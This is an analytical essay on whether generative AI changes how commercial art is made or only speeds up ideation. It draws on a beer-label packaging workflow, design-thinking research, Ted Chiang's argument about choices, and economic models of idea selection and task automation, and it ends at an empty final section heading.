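# AI in commercial art: does it change how the work is made, or only speed up the early stages?

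## The claim, and how a commercial art job is done

Commercial art is the making of images and designs for a paying client or a product. It includes illustration, advertising, branding, packaging, photography, and studio art for games and films. Since about 2022, people in these trades have had generative tools, which produce a new image, video, text or layout from a written request or an example picture. Many artists, art directors and studio heads think these tools can supply first ideas but cannot do the sustained work of turning an idea into a piece a client can print, publish or sell.

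*How to Make AI Art* (2023), Darrel Frost's art director's note for an issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review*, is an early and unusually clear version of this view. Frost used Midjourney, one of the first popular image generators, to produce dozens of candidate pictures for each article. Frost and an editor scrolled through them and discussed what worked, noticing things they would probably have missed without pictures. Professional illustrators then received several of the images as references and could stay close to them or try something else, at the magazine's regular rate either way. Frost found the generators "incredibly useful in brainstorming" but reported that they could not produce final art.

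Some of Frost's reasons concerned the pictures themselves. One result might be superb and the next might show arms growing out of a whale's head, and a prompt asking only for a scientist produced an old white man in a lab coat. Another reason was copyright, which is unrelated to what the software can draw. Frost assembled the picture at the top of the note from Midjourney output, so reference and final art were already not entirely separate. Another Columbia University magazine, Columbia Business, used AI for the cover and story illustrations of a whole issue.

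The tools of that period gave artists little control. The founder of Playform AI, a company with its own art generator, surveyed more than 500 artists and designers and reported the results in The Conversation. Respondents rated their control over the outcome between 4 and 5 out of 10, and half found the output interesting but too weak to use in their practice. The survey and Frost's note both concern software that is now old, but the view persists. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) quotes a professional who wanted AI to help bring ideas to life and "not take the wheel entirely".

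### A packaging job from brief to press

Hopkins and colleagues divide creative work into ideation, mockup and refinement, and draw the sequence as a martini glass on its side, wide at first and then narrow. In ideation, the artist looks for a direction worth developing, and production quality can wait. Once someone has chosen a direction, the artist develops it into a mockup, a concrete version that includes the product and the brand's identity. Refinement means making targeted corrections to a nearly finished piece. Everything after the choice of direction counts as execution.

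Suppose a small brewery wants labels for three beers, each showing the same heron in a different scene. Its brief covers who the labels should attract, the words and legal notices they must include, the bottle they must fit and the date the printer needs them.

The illustrator begins with research. In *How It Works*, the beer-label illustrator Giulio Villa says this takes one to two days and ends in a moodboard, a collection of reference images that shows the client the intended look. Villa uses AI tools at this stage to gather references and explore quickly, and does all the drawing by hand. Rough sketches come next. Lisa Mortberg's *Packaging design process* describes an exploratory phase in which the designer tries out colours and ideas and "quantity is more important than quality". In City Tech OpenLab's *Illustration Workflow Handout* (2018), which predates current AI image generators,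 the illustrator narrows many thumbnails (small, loose drawings) to a few that an art director can judge.

The next stage is what Giulio Villa calls the decision gate. The illustrator spends two to three days on a detailed, annotated sketch that settles composition, style and the main elements, and the client approves it or asks for changes. Large revisions belong here because the final drawing, which takes another three to four days, has not begun. On those figures, about half the working time passes before the final drawing starts.

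Giulio Villa draws that art in vector form, which stores lines and shapes as geometry so that a printer can enlarge them without blur. At this stage of the heron job, the three pictures have to match. The bird needs the same beak, markings and line weight on every label, and the beer's name has to stay legible on a curved bottle. Refinement fixes any remaining problems, such as a wing that crowds the lettering. The client then sees the label on a 3D model of the bottle, which packaging designers also call a mockup, in a narrower sense of the word.

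What the printer receives is a technical file. Deuce Studio's *The Packaging Design Process*, a packaging studio's guide, gives the usual contents:

- colours in CMYK, the four standard printing inks, or in a premixed Pantone ink where the shade must match exactly
- a resolution of at least 300 dots per inch
- a bleed, usually 3 mm of extra artwork beyond the cut edge
- a die line, the outline for cutting the package, that matches the supplier's template
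- letters converted to outlines, so that the type does not shift

Clients add their own rules. Advantus' *Product Packaging Standards*, the house rules of a product company, call for labelled layers, a die line on a separate locked layer, and brand colours and fonts throughout. Adobe, which sells software for this work, recommends separate layers for logos, backgrounds, illustrations and text so that the designer can edit each one without changing the others. If the brewery changes the strength of one beer, someone can update the number on the text layer. The designer's last task is likely to be a press check, a visit to the printer to oversee the first run, according to O'Reilly's *Phase 5: Design Finalization and Preproduction*.

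### How the tools make and edit pictures

Most image generators are diffusion models. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form. The software starts with an image of pure random noise. A neural network trained on a very large collection of images takes the noisy image and a numerical encoding of the written request, and computes how to move toward the average of all the clean images that could lie behind that noise. The software moves the image a small way and repeats, 40 times in the paper's set-up. One step is x_next = x_now + (t_next − t_now) · v(x_now, t_now, c), where x is the image, c encodes the request, v is the network's output and t falls from 1 (all noise) to 0 (a clean image). Broad shapes form first and fine detail last. Different starting noise gives a different picture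 for the same words, so a generator can produce dozens of options with little effort, but getting one particular picture may take many attempts.

Image-editing software takes an existing picture as an input as well as text. In *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), Batifol, Diagne and colleagues built such an editor by further training a text-to-image generator on millions of examples that link one image to another through an instruction. The software converts the existing picture into numerical tokens and joins them to the tokens of the picture in progress, so the network can draw on both at every step. Without an existing picture, the same network generates from words alone. Each edit therefore produces a new image that resembles the old one, whereas a retoucher working by hand leaves the pixels outside the edit unchanged. Faces and products can gradually change over a series of such edits. In June 2025,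 Batifol and colleagues called this an open problem that hurt storytelling and brand work, and they designed their model to reduce it.

The makers have worked on this since. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on 4 November, promises edits that keep characters, products and brand details consistent, and puts the use of the company's image tools at 4 billion pictures a week. Version 4.6 of Ideogram's model, released on 19 November, lets users mask one area, change only that, and keep refining the same image at up to 4K. A 4K image has roughly 4,000 pixels on its long side, enough for about 13 inches of print at 300 dots per inch, which is ample for a beer label but too little for a large poster. These are sellers' descriptions of their own products, but they show where the sellers think the demand lies. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), from September, also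 presents a feature that works up a person's rough sketch. Frost's illustrators worked the other way round, finishing ideas that the machine had roughed out.

A typical generator also returns one flat grid of pixels, without layers. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editable Visual Design*, argue that such a picture cannot serve as an editable deliverable, especially since its text is prone to errors. They keep the image model for pictures and give the rest of the job to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code. Working from the brief, the agent first has the image model render a possible version of the finished piece. It then obtains each element separately, sets the words as real text in web-page code, and repairs faults that show up when it renders the page. One dense field guide has 120 editable layers. The published cases are all single pages, and Ye and colleagues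 give no scores because people disagree about what makes a poster good. The output is web-page code, so a printer's file with Pantone inks and a die line would take further work.

Other developers are working on parts of the same problem. *LayerCanvas* (2026), a system for infographics, stores each piece of text with its font, size and position, so a user can swap English for another language without regenerating the image. *UniWorld-Design* (2026) includes a model that splits a finished picture into a stack of transparent layers. inclusionAI's *Ming-Image-0.2-Design-Layer*, which anyone can download, does this too, and can separate a drawn character into body parts and garments for an animator.

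### Three claims inside one view

The view that AI is good for ideas and no good for finished work contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Content | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability claim | Generative tools can produce ideas but cannot produce finished commercial work | Clients and printers accept files from the tools with no more correction than a professional's files need; or professionals find even the ideas too poor to use |
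| Process claim | The tools make the early stages faster and leave the way the work is made unchanged | Steps disappear, change order or pass to someone else; the ideas themselves differ because a tool suggested them |
| Value claim | People skilled in execution will therefore keep their work and pay | Commissions, rates or hiring for such people fall by more than other causes explain |

The value claim does not follow from the capability claim, despite its "therefore". Even if no tool could produce a printable label, the heron illustrator could lose income, because ideation took about half the days and the brewery might now do that part itself. Or the quicker start might let one illustrator take on the jobs that used to occupy two. Conversely, a tool might produce flawless files while clients keep hiring people, because they want a copyright they can enforce or someone to answer for mistakes.

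The process claim can be false even if the capability claim is true. In Creative Bloq's *AI was supposed to make artists' work easier*, the Scottish art director Paul Scott Canavan describes clients who generate a rough version of what they want and ask for "something like this". A person still makes the final art, as the capability claim predicts, but Canavan complains that the artist no longer gets to interpret a brief and that the work has become harder. The process claim could also hold while the capability claim is false, for example if a studio owned software that could finish a piece but let its artists use it only for references. The job would then run as before, with a shorter first stage.

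People who argue about AI in art are often arguing about different claims in the table. Canavan objects to what the tools do to the process. Giulio Villa uses them and defends something close to the process claim, in which AI speeds up research and a person does the work from the sketch onward. OpenAI and Ideogram dispute the capability claim, since they sell precise control over finished images.

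### Whose early stage?

Whether a stage counts as early depends on whose job it belongs to. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AIdeation*, divide film and game production into development, pre-production, production and post-production. Concept artists, who work out what a character, place or object will look like before anyone builds it, do most of their work in pre-production. That stage is near the beginning of the studio's process, but it is most of the concept artist's job, which has its own early and late phases. In the early "blue sky" phase, the artist researches, brainstorms and sketches until the art director or client approves a direction. In the final concept phase, the artist produces polished designs that 3D modellers and set builders work from.

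In a statement reported by PC Gamer, the head of the game studio Larian placed AI at the "very early ideation stages", which are close to the centre of a concept artist's work. A tool used only in the first tenth of a game's schedule could therefore take over a large share of a concept artist's job. The pictures it supplies may also lack what the studio hired the artist for. According to Creative Bloq, many artists complain that clients who bring in generated images have not considered how the concept works or how it looks from other angles. A generated scene also often gives no indication of what lies outside the frame.

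Something similar happened on a small scale in Frost's experiment. In the City Tech OpenLab handout, the illustrator brainstorms and draws the thumbnails. At CJR, the art director and an editor went through dozens of pictures before they took the job to an illustrator, so they had already done part of the illustrator's first stage. The illustrators lost no money because the magazine kept the rate the same, but a client who paid by the hour would have had a reason to pay less.

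## Can having the idea be separated from making the work?

For each CJR illustration, Frost and an editor found ideas with an image generator, and an illustrator then made the picture. People who think AI leaves commercial art much as it was take a division like this for granted. Their argument runs:

1. Creative work has a phase of having the idea and a later phase of making the piece.
2. Generative tools help only with the idea.
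3. Making the piece is the core of the work.
4. Therefore the tools leave the core of the work untouched.

The view that AI only speeds up the early stages of commercial art rests on three assumptions. The first, that the tools help only with ideas, can be checked by testing their output. The second, that making is the core of the work, is open to dispute inside the trade, since advertising agencies sell ideas and often pay someone else to draw them. If the idea is the core, a tool that is good at ideas already affects the core of the work. The third assumption, which is unstated, is that the making goes the same way wherever the idea came from. This is easiest to believe if the idea is complete before anyone starts on the piece.

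### Models that put the idea first

Graham Wallas set out the best-known division of creative thinking into stages in *The Art of Thought* (1926). In preparation, a person studies the problem. In incubation, they think about something else. In illumination, the idea arrives, and in verification, they check it and work it out. Wallas relied heavily on scientists' memories of their discoveries, and warned that in everyday thinking the stages constantly overlap.

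James Webb Young, an American advertising executive, gave his industry a similar recipe some years later. *Creative Expertise and Generative AI in Visual Design Practice* (Matthews, Nairn and colleagues, 2026) lists his five stages as immersion, digestion, incubation, illumination and verification. Following them, the illustrator of the heron labels would collect material about herons, beer and the brewery's customers, look for connections, put the job aside and wait. Once the idea came, the illustrator would make it workable and fit it to the brief. Young advised people to show a new idea to others at this point, because they would see possibilities its author had missed. Even in this model, the idea keeps changing after it arrives.

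In *The Principles of Art* (1938), the philosopher R. G. Collingwood defined craft as work in which the maker knows the result before starting, as a joiner knows the size of a table before cutting the wood. He thought art could be made without such a plan. He imagined a sculptor playing with clay who finds it turning into a small dancing figure, and he believed artists discover what they have to express by expressing it. Planned works can also be art, in his view, and one object can be both art and craft.

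By this test a beer label is largely craft, because the client settles its purpose, size and wording in advance. Commercial jobs also have a formal boundary between plan and execution. At Giulio Villa's decision gate, the client approves a detailed sketch before Villa starts the final drawing. This everyday practice is better evidence for two phases than the theories are. But Villa has by then spent two or three days drawing the sketch, so the gate separates an agreed idea from its final rendering. Having the idea and drawing it still happen together, before the client approves the sketch.

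### A drawing problem that changed the idea

Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think while they work, gave the classic account of this in *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation* (1983). He follows a twenty-minute review in an architecture school. A student he calls Petra cannot fit her design for an elementary school to its sloping site. Her teacher, Quist, lays tracing paper over her sketches and draws as he talks.

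Schön and Wiggins (1992), in *Kinds of Seeing in Designing*, analyse in detail a change Petra had already made because of what she saw on paper. She had drawn six separate classrooms, judged them too small to do much with, and joined them in pairs to make three L-shapes. Once she had drawn the L-shapes, she saw two effects she had not been aiming at. Each L-shape put neighbouring grades together, which she wanted anyway for educational reasons, and the L-shapes created a space she called a "home base".

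Quist takes the geometry of the L-shapes as the rule for the site and cuts the classrooms into the slope, one to a level. The ground falls by up to 15 feet across the three levels, which allows steps of up to 5 feet. Quist notices that 5 feet is about the height of the tallest child, so each step can form a nook. The levels now need retaining walls or steps, which also mark where one level ends and the next begins. The gallery, which Petra had thought of as a general pass-through, marks the change of level and gives a view down. Petra came to the review with the problem of fitting a shape to a hill, but by the end the central idea is the gallery, which Quist calls, "in a very minor way", the major thing.

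Schön compares this to a conversation. The designer makes a change, looks at what it did, and responds to its unplanned effects, which he calls "back-talk". Schön and Wiggins argue that designers cannot avoid such surprises by thinking harder beforehand, because they do not know everything a change will affect and could not keep it all in mind if they did. So they work on one thing at a time, such as form, and discover the effects on use or atmosphere when they look. In *Bringing Design to Software*, Schön describes designers who respond to a surprise by stopping to rethink the whole problem, and who revise the end as well as the means. On Collingwood's definition, such work is no longer pure craft, even with a client and a list of requirements.

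The same could happen with the heron. Suppose the illustrator draws the bird upright, as the brewery expects, and finds that its neck runs into the name of the beer. Folding the neck down clears the space but makes the bird look asleep. A sleeping heron suggests night, which suits the stout, so the illustrator proposes dawn, noon and night for the three labels. No written request would have included this theme, because nobody had thought of it until the illustrator fixed the spacing.

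The architecture researcher Gabriela Goldschmidt found the same thing in a child's drawing. In *The Backtalk of Self-Generated Sketches* (2003), a nine-year-old called Naomi looks at a photograph of a couple embracing on a bench beside another woman, and draws what she thinks the other woman imagines. Naomi makes the woman's dress too wide, decides that the woman must be pregnant, and adds the pregnancy to the story. Goldschmidt argues that people get more information out of a sketch than they put into it, though she acknowledges that the experimenter's question may have prompted Naomi's explanation.

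In a study Masaki Suwa and Barbara Tversky published in 1997, two practising architects and seven architecture students sketched designs for an art museum, then watched video of themselves and reported what they had been thinking. Both groups got new information from their sketches. The architects were better at connecting visible features, such as the gap between two shapes, to how the building would be used, such as how visitors would move around, and they followed such thoughts further.

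This evidence is thin. Schön worked from a single lesson, Schön and Wiggins admit that such a record is slender evidence of what a designer is thinking, and Suwa and Tversky relied on people's memories. Malinin argues in *Situated Design-Thinking in Architectural Practice* that Schön never gave design practice the intellectual credibility he had promised. The studies also concern sketching, when a design is still loose, so they give little reason to expect new ideas from an illustrator who is redrawing an approved sketch in vector form. But sketching is part of the early work people mean when they say AI is good for ideas, so the process claim depends most on idea and drawing being separate at this stage.

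### Counting choices

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024). He proposes that art results from making many choices. A ten-thousand-word story takes roughly ten thousand, while a hundred-word prompt contains about a hundred, so the program must make the rest. It can average other writers' choices, which gives bland text, or imitate one writer, which gives derivative text. Chiang thinks the same holds for painting, though the choices are harder to count. The image generator he discusses accepted prompts of up to 4,000 characters, too few to describe every detail of a scene.

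Chiang says that AI companies in effect promise art that is all inspiration and no perspiration. He thinks the two are hard to separate, because the countless small choices made in carrying out a work matter as much as the few large ones made in conceiving it. He applies this to entertainment as well as high art. He doubts that a good thriller would be as entertaining if someone replaced every sentence with another that meant the same.

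Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, questions defining art by the decisions its maker makes, asking what ratio of decisions to canvas would qualify a picture. One famous collage was made by dropping strips of paper and pasting them where they fell, and critics once ridiculed Manet and Monet because their pictures seemed to take too little effort. Boucher, in *Yes, AI makes "Art"*, finds this definition too vague to use. These are good objections, but commercial work does not have to qualify as art. Whoever makes the small choices still determines much of how a piece looks, and a person who only writes a short prompt leaves most of them to the software.

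Chiang himself compares text-to-image generators with photography. He suspects that early photographers seemed only to set up the camera and start the exposure. People later found a vast number of choices to make, and a professional's pictures now look different from an amateur's. Chiang doubts that text-to-image generators offer a comparable range of choices. Wong thinks the comparison with the camera holds. The camera's history at least suggests that a tool's first years are a poor guide to how many choices it will offer. When Chiang wrote, some generators already let users mask one area or start from a sketch, in addition to writing a prompt.

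A photographer also leaves most of the detail in a picture to whatever is in front of the lens. The photographer's choices still count because moving a light or changing the aperture has an effect they can learn to predict. The effect of a prompt is less predictable because each picture starts from random noise.

### Plans that other people carry out

Art directors like Frost make a few large choices and leave the small ones to others. Wong mentions Andy Warhol, who used mass production and called his studio the Factory. Few people would deny that art directors do creative work, so making few choices does not by itself make someone's work uncreative.

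Art direction does not show that having the idea is separate from making the work, because the idea changes as the work is made. The director sees something in the small choices in the illustrator's sketches and asks for a change. The director and illustrator share the process Schön described, in which the idea changed as Quist drew over Petra's plan. A generator can take the illustrator's place, but then nobody in the exchange learns from drawing.

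The American artist Sol LeWitt deliberately separated having the idea from making the work. In *Paragraphs on Conceptual Art* (1967), he wrote that the conceptual artist makes all the decisions beforehand and that "the execution is a perfunctory affair". In *Sentences on Conceptual Art* (1969), he warned that an artist who changes his mind midway compromises the result. LeWitt wrote plans for wall drawings and had other people draw them. According to *Like a musical score* (2024), he often compared himself to a composer whose music others perform. If creative work in general fits this model, a person with a good idea needs only something to carry it out.

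In LeWitt's own account, the wall drawings do not cleanly separate the idea from the making. In a text in *Sol LeWitt. Wall Drawings from 1968 to 2007*, he says that each draftsman understands the same plan differently, that the artist does not foresee what the draftsman will contribute, and that the two become collaborators. The Cahiers d'Art Institute adds that he left significant decisions to his drafters in many works and credited them by name. The *Sentences* also mention that execution can have side effects the artist cannot imagine. These may become ideas, which LeWitt's rule was to save for new works.

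LeWitt could protect the original idea because he chose ideas that did not depend on the details. He favoured simple, deliberately uninteresting forms, and wrote that what a work looks like "isn't too important". But a brewery cares a great deal what its heron looks like. LeWitt's model fits its nearest commercial equivalent well: a set of brand rules like Advantus's, which one person writes so that others can lay out packages with few further decisions. He also said that other ways of working suit other artists.

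### Long sessions with a generator

The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI image generator, to arrive at 20 for an exhibition. Chiang, who reports the figures, accepts that a person who exercised very fine control over many sessions could deserve to be called an artist. But Miller could not get comparable results from later versions, and Chiang suspects that he was using the software for something its makers never intended. A company that sells easy image generation has no obvious reason to support a user who spends months on one picture. Chiang's argument is therefore mainly about quick use, and does not settle how days spent with a generator compare with days spent drawing.

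In a study by Matthews and colleagues, five academics who teach visual design, all with industry experience, had ten days to work on a fictional brief for a cereal made from a grain called Nord Grain Zero. They needed a name, a logo, packaging, posters and a short video advertisement, and had to try AI tools first for everything. In one case the software unexpectedly added small zeros as a decorative motif, and the participant saw the link with the product's name and built the motif into the final concept. This is back-talk in Schön's sense, although the software made the picture.

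Participants spent much of their effort protecting a chosen direction from one version to the next, which Petra did not have to do. Matthews and colleagues call this work "stabilisation" and treat it as distinct from judging or selecting images. Correcting one element often spoiled another. One participant repeatedly asked for grain-coloured loops and kept getting rainbow ones. When Petra redrew her classrooms, the rest of the plan stayed the same, so she could see what her change had done. When several things shift at once, a designer cannot easily tell which change caused which effect, and learns less from looking. Some participants ended up pasting separately generated parts together by hand in Photoshop or Illustrator, and many settled for merely adequate results.

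The study is limited because its participants were analysing their own experience and because the rule that they use AI first kept them from working as they normally would. Newer editing tools may also be better at leaving the rest of a picture unchanged, as their sellers promise. Long sessions do involve many choices and some discoveries, so the objection that prompts are too short does not apply to them.

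### What words leave out

Adobe's *You can't describe your way to great design*, by a designer who has spent fifteen years making the company's creative tools, criticises the reliance on description. A creative director working on a campaign image might, without planning to, lay a paper texture over a portrait, cool the colours, then copy a layer and fade it to see what happens to the contrast. Working by hand, the director sees each result in under a second and gets the idea for the next change from it. With a prompt, the director has to describe the change, wait, judge the result and describe again, and by then the impulse has gone. The designer thinks that pointing at a layer and typing an instruction is no better, because the director is still translating a visual decision into words.

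Adobe sells the kind of canvas the essay recommends, though it also sells an image generator that the essay criticises. Quist's lesson supports part of the argument. Schön notes that Quist often uses words like "here" and "this", which Petra can follow only by watching him draw, and that his lines are unclear until he explains them. Nobody could have worked out how to arrange the school from a transcript without the sketches.

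Some of the complaint may soon be out of date. Waiting matters less as software gets faster, and a tool that accepts a rough sketch lets people show what they cannot describe. But neither helps with the sleeping heron, because a person cannot ask for an effect that nobody has thought of yet.

### When the first image comes from a tool

If people get ideas by drawing, a tool that supplies the first image changes the process even when a person does all the finishing. A generator might give the brewery a heron that already sits clear of the lettering. The illustrator would never struggle with the neck, and so would not arrive at the sleeping bird. An accident in the generated image might lead to a different idea, as the zeros did for the cereal. Either way, the label would be different, even though the illustrator drew every line of the final art. A generated picture also comes with its light,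 texture and detail in place, while a rough sketch leaves most of that undecided and so leaves more to reinterpret. Experiments on design fixation, the habit of sticking to features of an example already seen, test how strongly a first picture limits later ones.

Some illustrators refuse to use AI even for preliminary work on these grounds. David Palumbo, who has worked in commercial art for nearly two decades, wrote on the illustrators' site Muddy Colors about a job he abandoned after eight weeks, when the client wanted him to start over for the fourth time. Someone told him he could have saved dozens of hours by making the sketches with AI. Palumbo answers that the early stages "set in motion everything that follows", and that a generated sketch would leave him painting by numbers on a design he did not create. He also expects artists who hand over part of the work to lose skill and the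 distinctive voice that clients pay for. Concept artists have a related complaint about the references that clients generate with AI.

One reader objected that AI lets people explore ideas on a scale that is otherwise impossible. Palumbo replied that picking from images you did not design skips the discovery, but he conceded that artists who used apprentices or studios were a fair comparison. He is only one person, but people in other arts agree with him. Ge Wang (2025) writes in *GenAI Art Is the Least Imaginative Use of AI Imaginable* that people making music realise what they are trying to say while they are making the piece. Bubenik argues in *Why AI will never create real art* that part of art's value lies in how the artist got there. That matters less to a client buying a label, who pays mainly for the result, but Wang's point still applies because it concerns where the result comes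 from.

Illustrators have always started from other people's pictures, and even Quist compares his gallery to something the Finnish architect Alvar Aalto would invent. But a moodboard influences the work less than a complete composition made for the job. An illustrator working from photographs of herons still has to decide where to put the bird, the name and the background, and can still run into the problem with the neck.

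The order of work matters too. An artist can sketch first and have software work up the sketch, a use OpenAI now advertises. The artist then keeps the sketching stage, where drawing is known to produce ideas, and hands over some of the finishing. This reverses the usual advice to use AI for ideas and people for execution. The software would then make the small choices that Chiang values.

None of this shows that the changed process is worse. Wong suggests that AI could help people visualise colour schemes, or that its mistakes could give them a starting point. But whether AI changes the process is a separate question from whether it improves the work. The claim that AI only speeds up the early stages is plausible for an illustrator like Villa, who uses it only for research, and fails when the software supplies the composition.

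If having the idea can't be separated from making the work, it is also hard to argue that image generators are good at ideas but bad at execution. An image generator can suggest a visual idea only by producing a picture, so anyone who finds its ideas good is already giving its execution some credit. Someone who finds the execution empty, as Chiang does, has a reason to distrust the ideas too.

A year later, in *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), an interview from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, Chiang still found it hard to imagine AI helping writers do good work, partly because writing costs so little. A pencil will do nearly everything a word processor does, whereas a film's budget limits what its makers can attempt. Commercial illustration lies somewhere between the two. An illustrator whose fee covers three days of sketching has to stop after three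 days, whether or not they have found the best idea, and a tool that makes each attempt cheaper lets them make more attempts for the same fee.

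## What cheaper ideas do to the time, quality and pay of a job

If first ideas take less time to produce, an illustrator can look for a better one, take more care over the final drawing, take on another job or charge less. We can calculate how much time is saved and what having more ideas to choose from is worth. The effect on pay is harder to predict, because it depends on how the parts of the job fit together and how clients respond.

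### How much time there is to save

In a 40-hour job with 8 hours of ideation, 24 of mockup and 8 of refinement, a tool that cuts ideation to 2 hours saves 6 hours, or 15% of the job. Even instant ideas could save only 20%. Cutting the mockup to 6 hours would save 18 hours, or 45%.

The smaller saving is also easy to lose. If starting from a generated picture adds 4 hours of revision, the job takes 38 hours and the saving falls to 5%. The illustrator might spend those hours working out how the heron looks from behind, or persuading a client who has become attached to the picture that it will not fit the bottle.

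The time saved varies from job to job. On Giulio Villa's beer-label schedule, cutting the research would save about 20% of the time, and cutting the sketch as well would save more than half. The saving therefore depends heavily on whether "early stages" includes the sketch.

How the illustrator charges determines who gains from the saved time. At a fixed fee of $2,000, the illustrator earns $50 an hour if the job takes 40 hours, about $53 if it takes 38 and about $59 if it takes 34. An illustrator who charges $50 an hour earns $300 less on the 34-hour job and needs about 18% more jobs to fill the same week. The illustrator on a fixed fee keeps the gain only until a rival with the same software offers to do the job for $1,700.

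### The best of many ideas

The illustrator could instead still spend all 8 hours on ideas and produce far more of them. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) point out that an organisation choosing ideas would rather have 99 bad ones and one outstanding one than 100 that are merely good. They argue that the quality of the chosen idea depends on the ideas' average quality, their number, how widely they vary in quality and how well people can tell the good from the bad.

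If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two in three ideas lie within one standard deviation of the average. The best of 3 independent ideas will typically be 0.85 standard deviations above the average, the best of 10 will be 1.54 above it, and the best of 100 will be 2.51 above it. Each extra idea adds less than the one before, but the best of 100 is still much better than the best of 3.

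This assumes that the ideas are independent. A hundred pictures that one generator makes from one request have a lot in common, and some experiments have found that people who start from AI output produce a narrower range of ideas. If the correlation between the ideas is 0.75, the quality of each idea is √0.75 · S + √0.25 · D, where S is the same for the whole batch, D is particular to the idea, and each has a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the best idea selects only for a high D, so the gain from choosing is half what it would be with independent ideas. The best of 100 similar ideas lies 1.25 standard deviations above the average, which is less than the best of 10 independent ones, and it would take more than 500 similar ideas to match those 10. If the whole batch is based on a misreading of the brief, S is low, and choosing among the ideas cannot raise it.

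People also choose badly among ideas. In an experiment by Girotra and colleagues, some groups worked together throughout, while in others the members worked alone before meeting. About 20 people rated each idea, and about 40 consumers said whether they would buy a product based on it. Both kinds of group were weak at picking their own best ideas. If a person's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the ideas' true quality, the gain from choosing among independent ideas is half what it would be with perfect judgment. The loss is greater with similar ideas, because the differences between them are smaller but the person's errors are just as large.

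| Number of ideas | Independent, perfect judgement | Similar, perfect judgement | Independent, imperfect judgement | Similar, imperfect judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.35 |

With this level of judgement, 100 similar ideas are worth slightly less than 3 independent ones. Looking through 100 pictures at two minutes each also takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, more than half of the 6 hours that the tool saved.

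The table assumes that the tool's ideas are as good on average as the artist's. If they are half a standard deviation better, the best of 100 similar ideas, perfectly judged, rises to 1.75 and beats the best of 10 independent ones. If they are half a standard deviation worse, it falls to 0.75, below the best of 3. The calculation doesn't measure the quality of a generator's ideas, but it shows that their number alone is weak evidence of how good the best one will be. If the generated ideas are added to the artist's own instead of replacing them, the best idea available can't get worse, though it may be harder to find.

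Groups whose members began alone produced about three times as many ideas in the same working time, and the ideas were better. Ideas that built on an earlier idea were worse on average than the rest. The participants were inventing products in a laboratory, so the result does not transfer directly to pictures. But it gives illustrators some reason to sketch before opening the generator, and to be wary of asking for many variations on one image.

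The normal curve also leaves out how an idea changes as someone works on it. The sleeping heron would not have been in a first round of ideas, because it did not exist until the illustrator tried to fit the neck around the lettering. Girotra and colleagues define an idea's quality as its expected value if people develop it as well as possible. Nobody can judge that from a thumbnail with any certainty, which is one reason organisations usually take several ideas forward.

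### When the stages depend on one another

Economists often treat a job as a list of tasks and ask how many a machine could do. By that measure, the heron job would be 20% exposed to an ideation tool. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, argue that such sums overstate how much work people will lose when the quality of one task affects the value of the others. The title refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Michael Kremer used it in 1993 to describe production in which one bad part can ruin the whole. In such a model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so a beautiful drawing of a dull idea makes a dull label, and a good idea is wasted if the printer cannot use the file.

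The essay by aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the mathematics. A worker has h hours to divide among n equally important tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. Before automation, each task gets h/n hours, and output is (a·h/n)^n. If a machine does k of the tasks at quality θ, the worker divides the same hours among the remaining n − k, and output becomes θ^k · (a·h/(n−k))^(n−k). Output rises if

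θ > (a·h/n) · ((n−k)/n)^((n−k)/k).

Suppose a 40-hour job has three equally important stages, ideation, mockup and refinement, and each gets 13 hours and 20 minutes. If software takes over ideation, the artist can spend 20 hours on each of the other two. Each is then 1.5 times as good, and together they multiply the quality of the result by 2.25, so the finished piece improves as long as the software's ideas are more than 44% as good as the artist's. Even mediocre generated ideas could therefore lead to better work, and the artist's time would be worth more. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

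The example overstates the tool's benefit, because a drawing does not get twice as good when an illustrator spends twice as long on it. More important, the drawing benefits only if the artist keeps the saved hours. If the client pays for only 34 hours because ideation now takes 2, the job is cheaper but the artist has no extra time for the drawing.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models how the order of steps in a job affects which ones AI does, and it gives a reason to doubt that AI will stay in the early stages. A person has to check what the software produces, but one check at the end can cover several steps in a row. Suppose that each check takes 2 hours and a failed attempt means starting again. Placing the heron on the label takes the illustrator 3 hours by hand. The software gets it right half the time, so using it would take 4 hours of checking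 on average, and the illustrator does this step by hand. The software colours the heron correctly 80% of the time, so that step takes 2.5 hours of checking on average. Done separately, the two steps take 5.5 hours. If the software does both before anyone checks, it succeeds 40% of the time and the checking takes 5 hours on average. It is therefore quicker to give the software both steps, even though the illustrator is faster at placing the heron when that step is done separately.

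A small improvement in the software can therefore take a whole step of the job away from the illustrator. If the software placed the heron correctly 45% of the time, doing both steps in one go would take about 5.6 hours, and the illustrator would keep the placing. At 46%, it would take about 5.4 hours, and the illustrator would lose that step. This makes it risky to infer from a few years of little change that illustrators will keep the later stages. The mockup follows directly from the idea, so a client who already uses the software for the idea may find it cheaper to have it make the mockup too.

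Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern in records of work. They combined official descriptions of occupations with data on how people use Anthropic's models, and found that the steps AI carries out tend to be next to each other. Similar steps were more likely to be done by AI in workflows where AI also did the neighbouring steps. The evidence comes more from offices than from studios, and a language model supplied the order of the steps for most occupations, though the pattern also held for business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

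### When finishing pays more, and when it pays less

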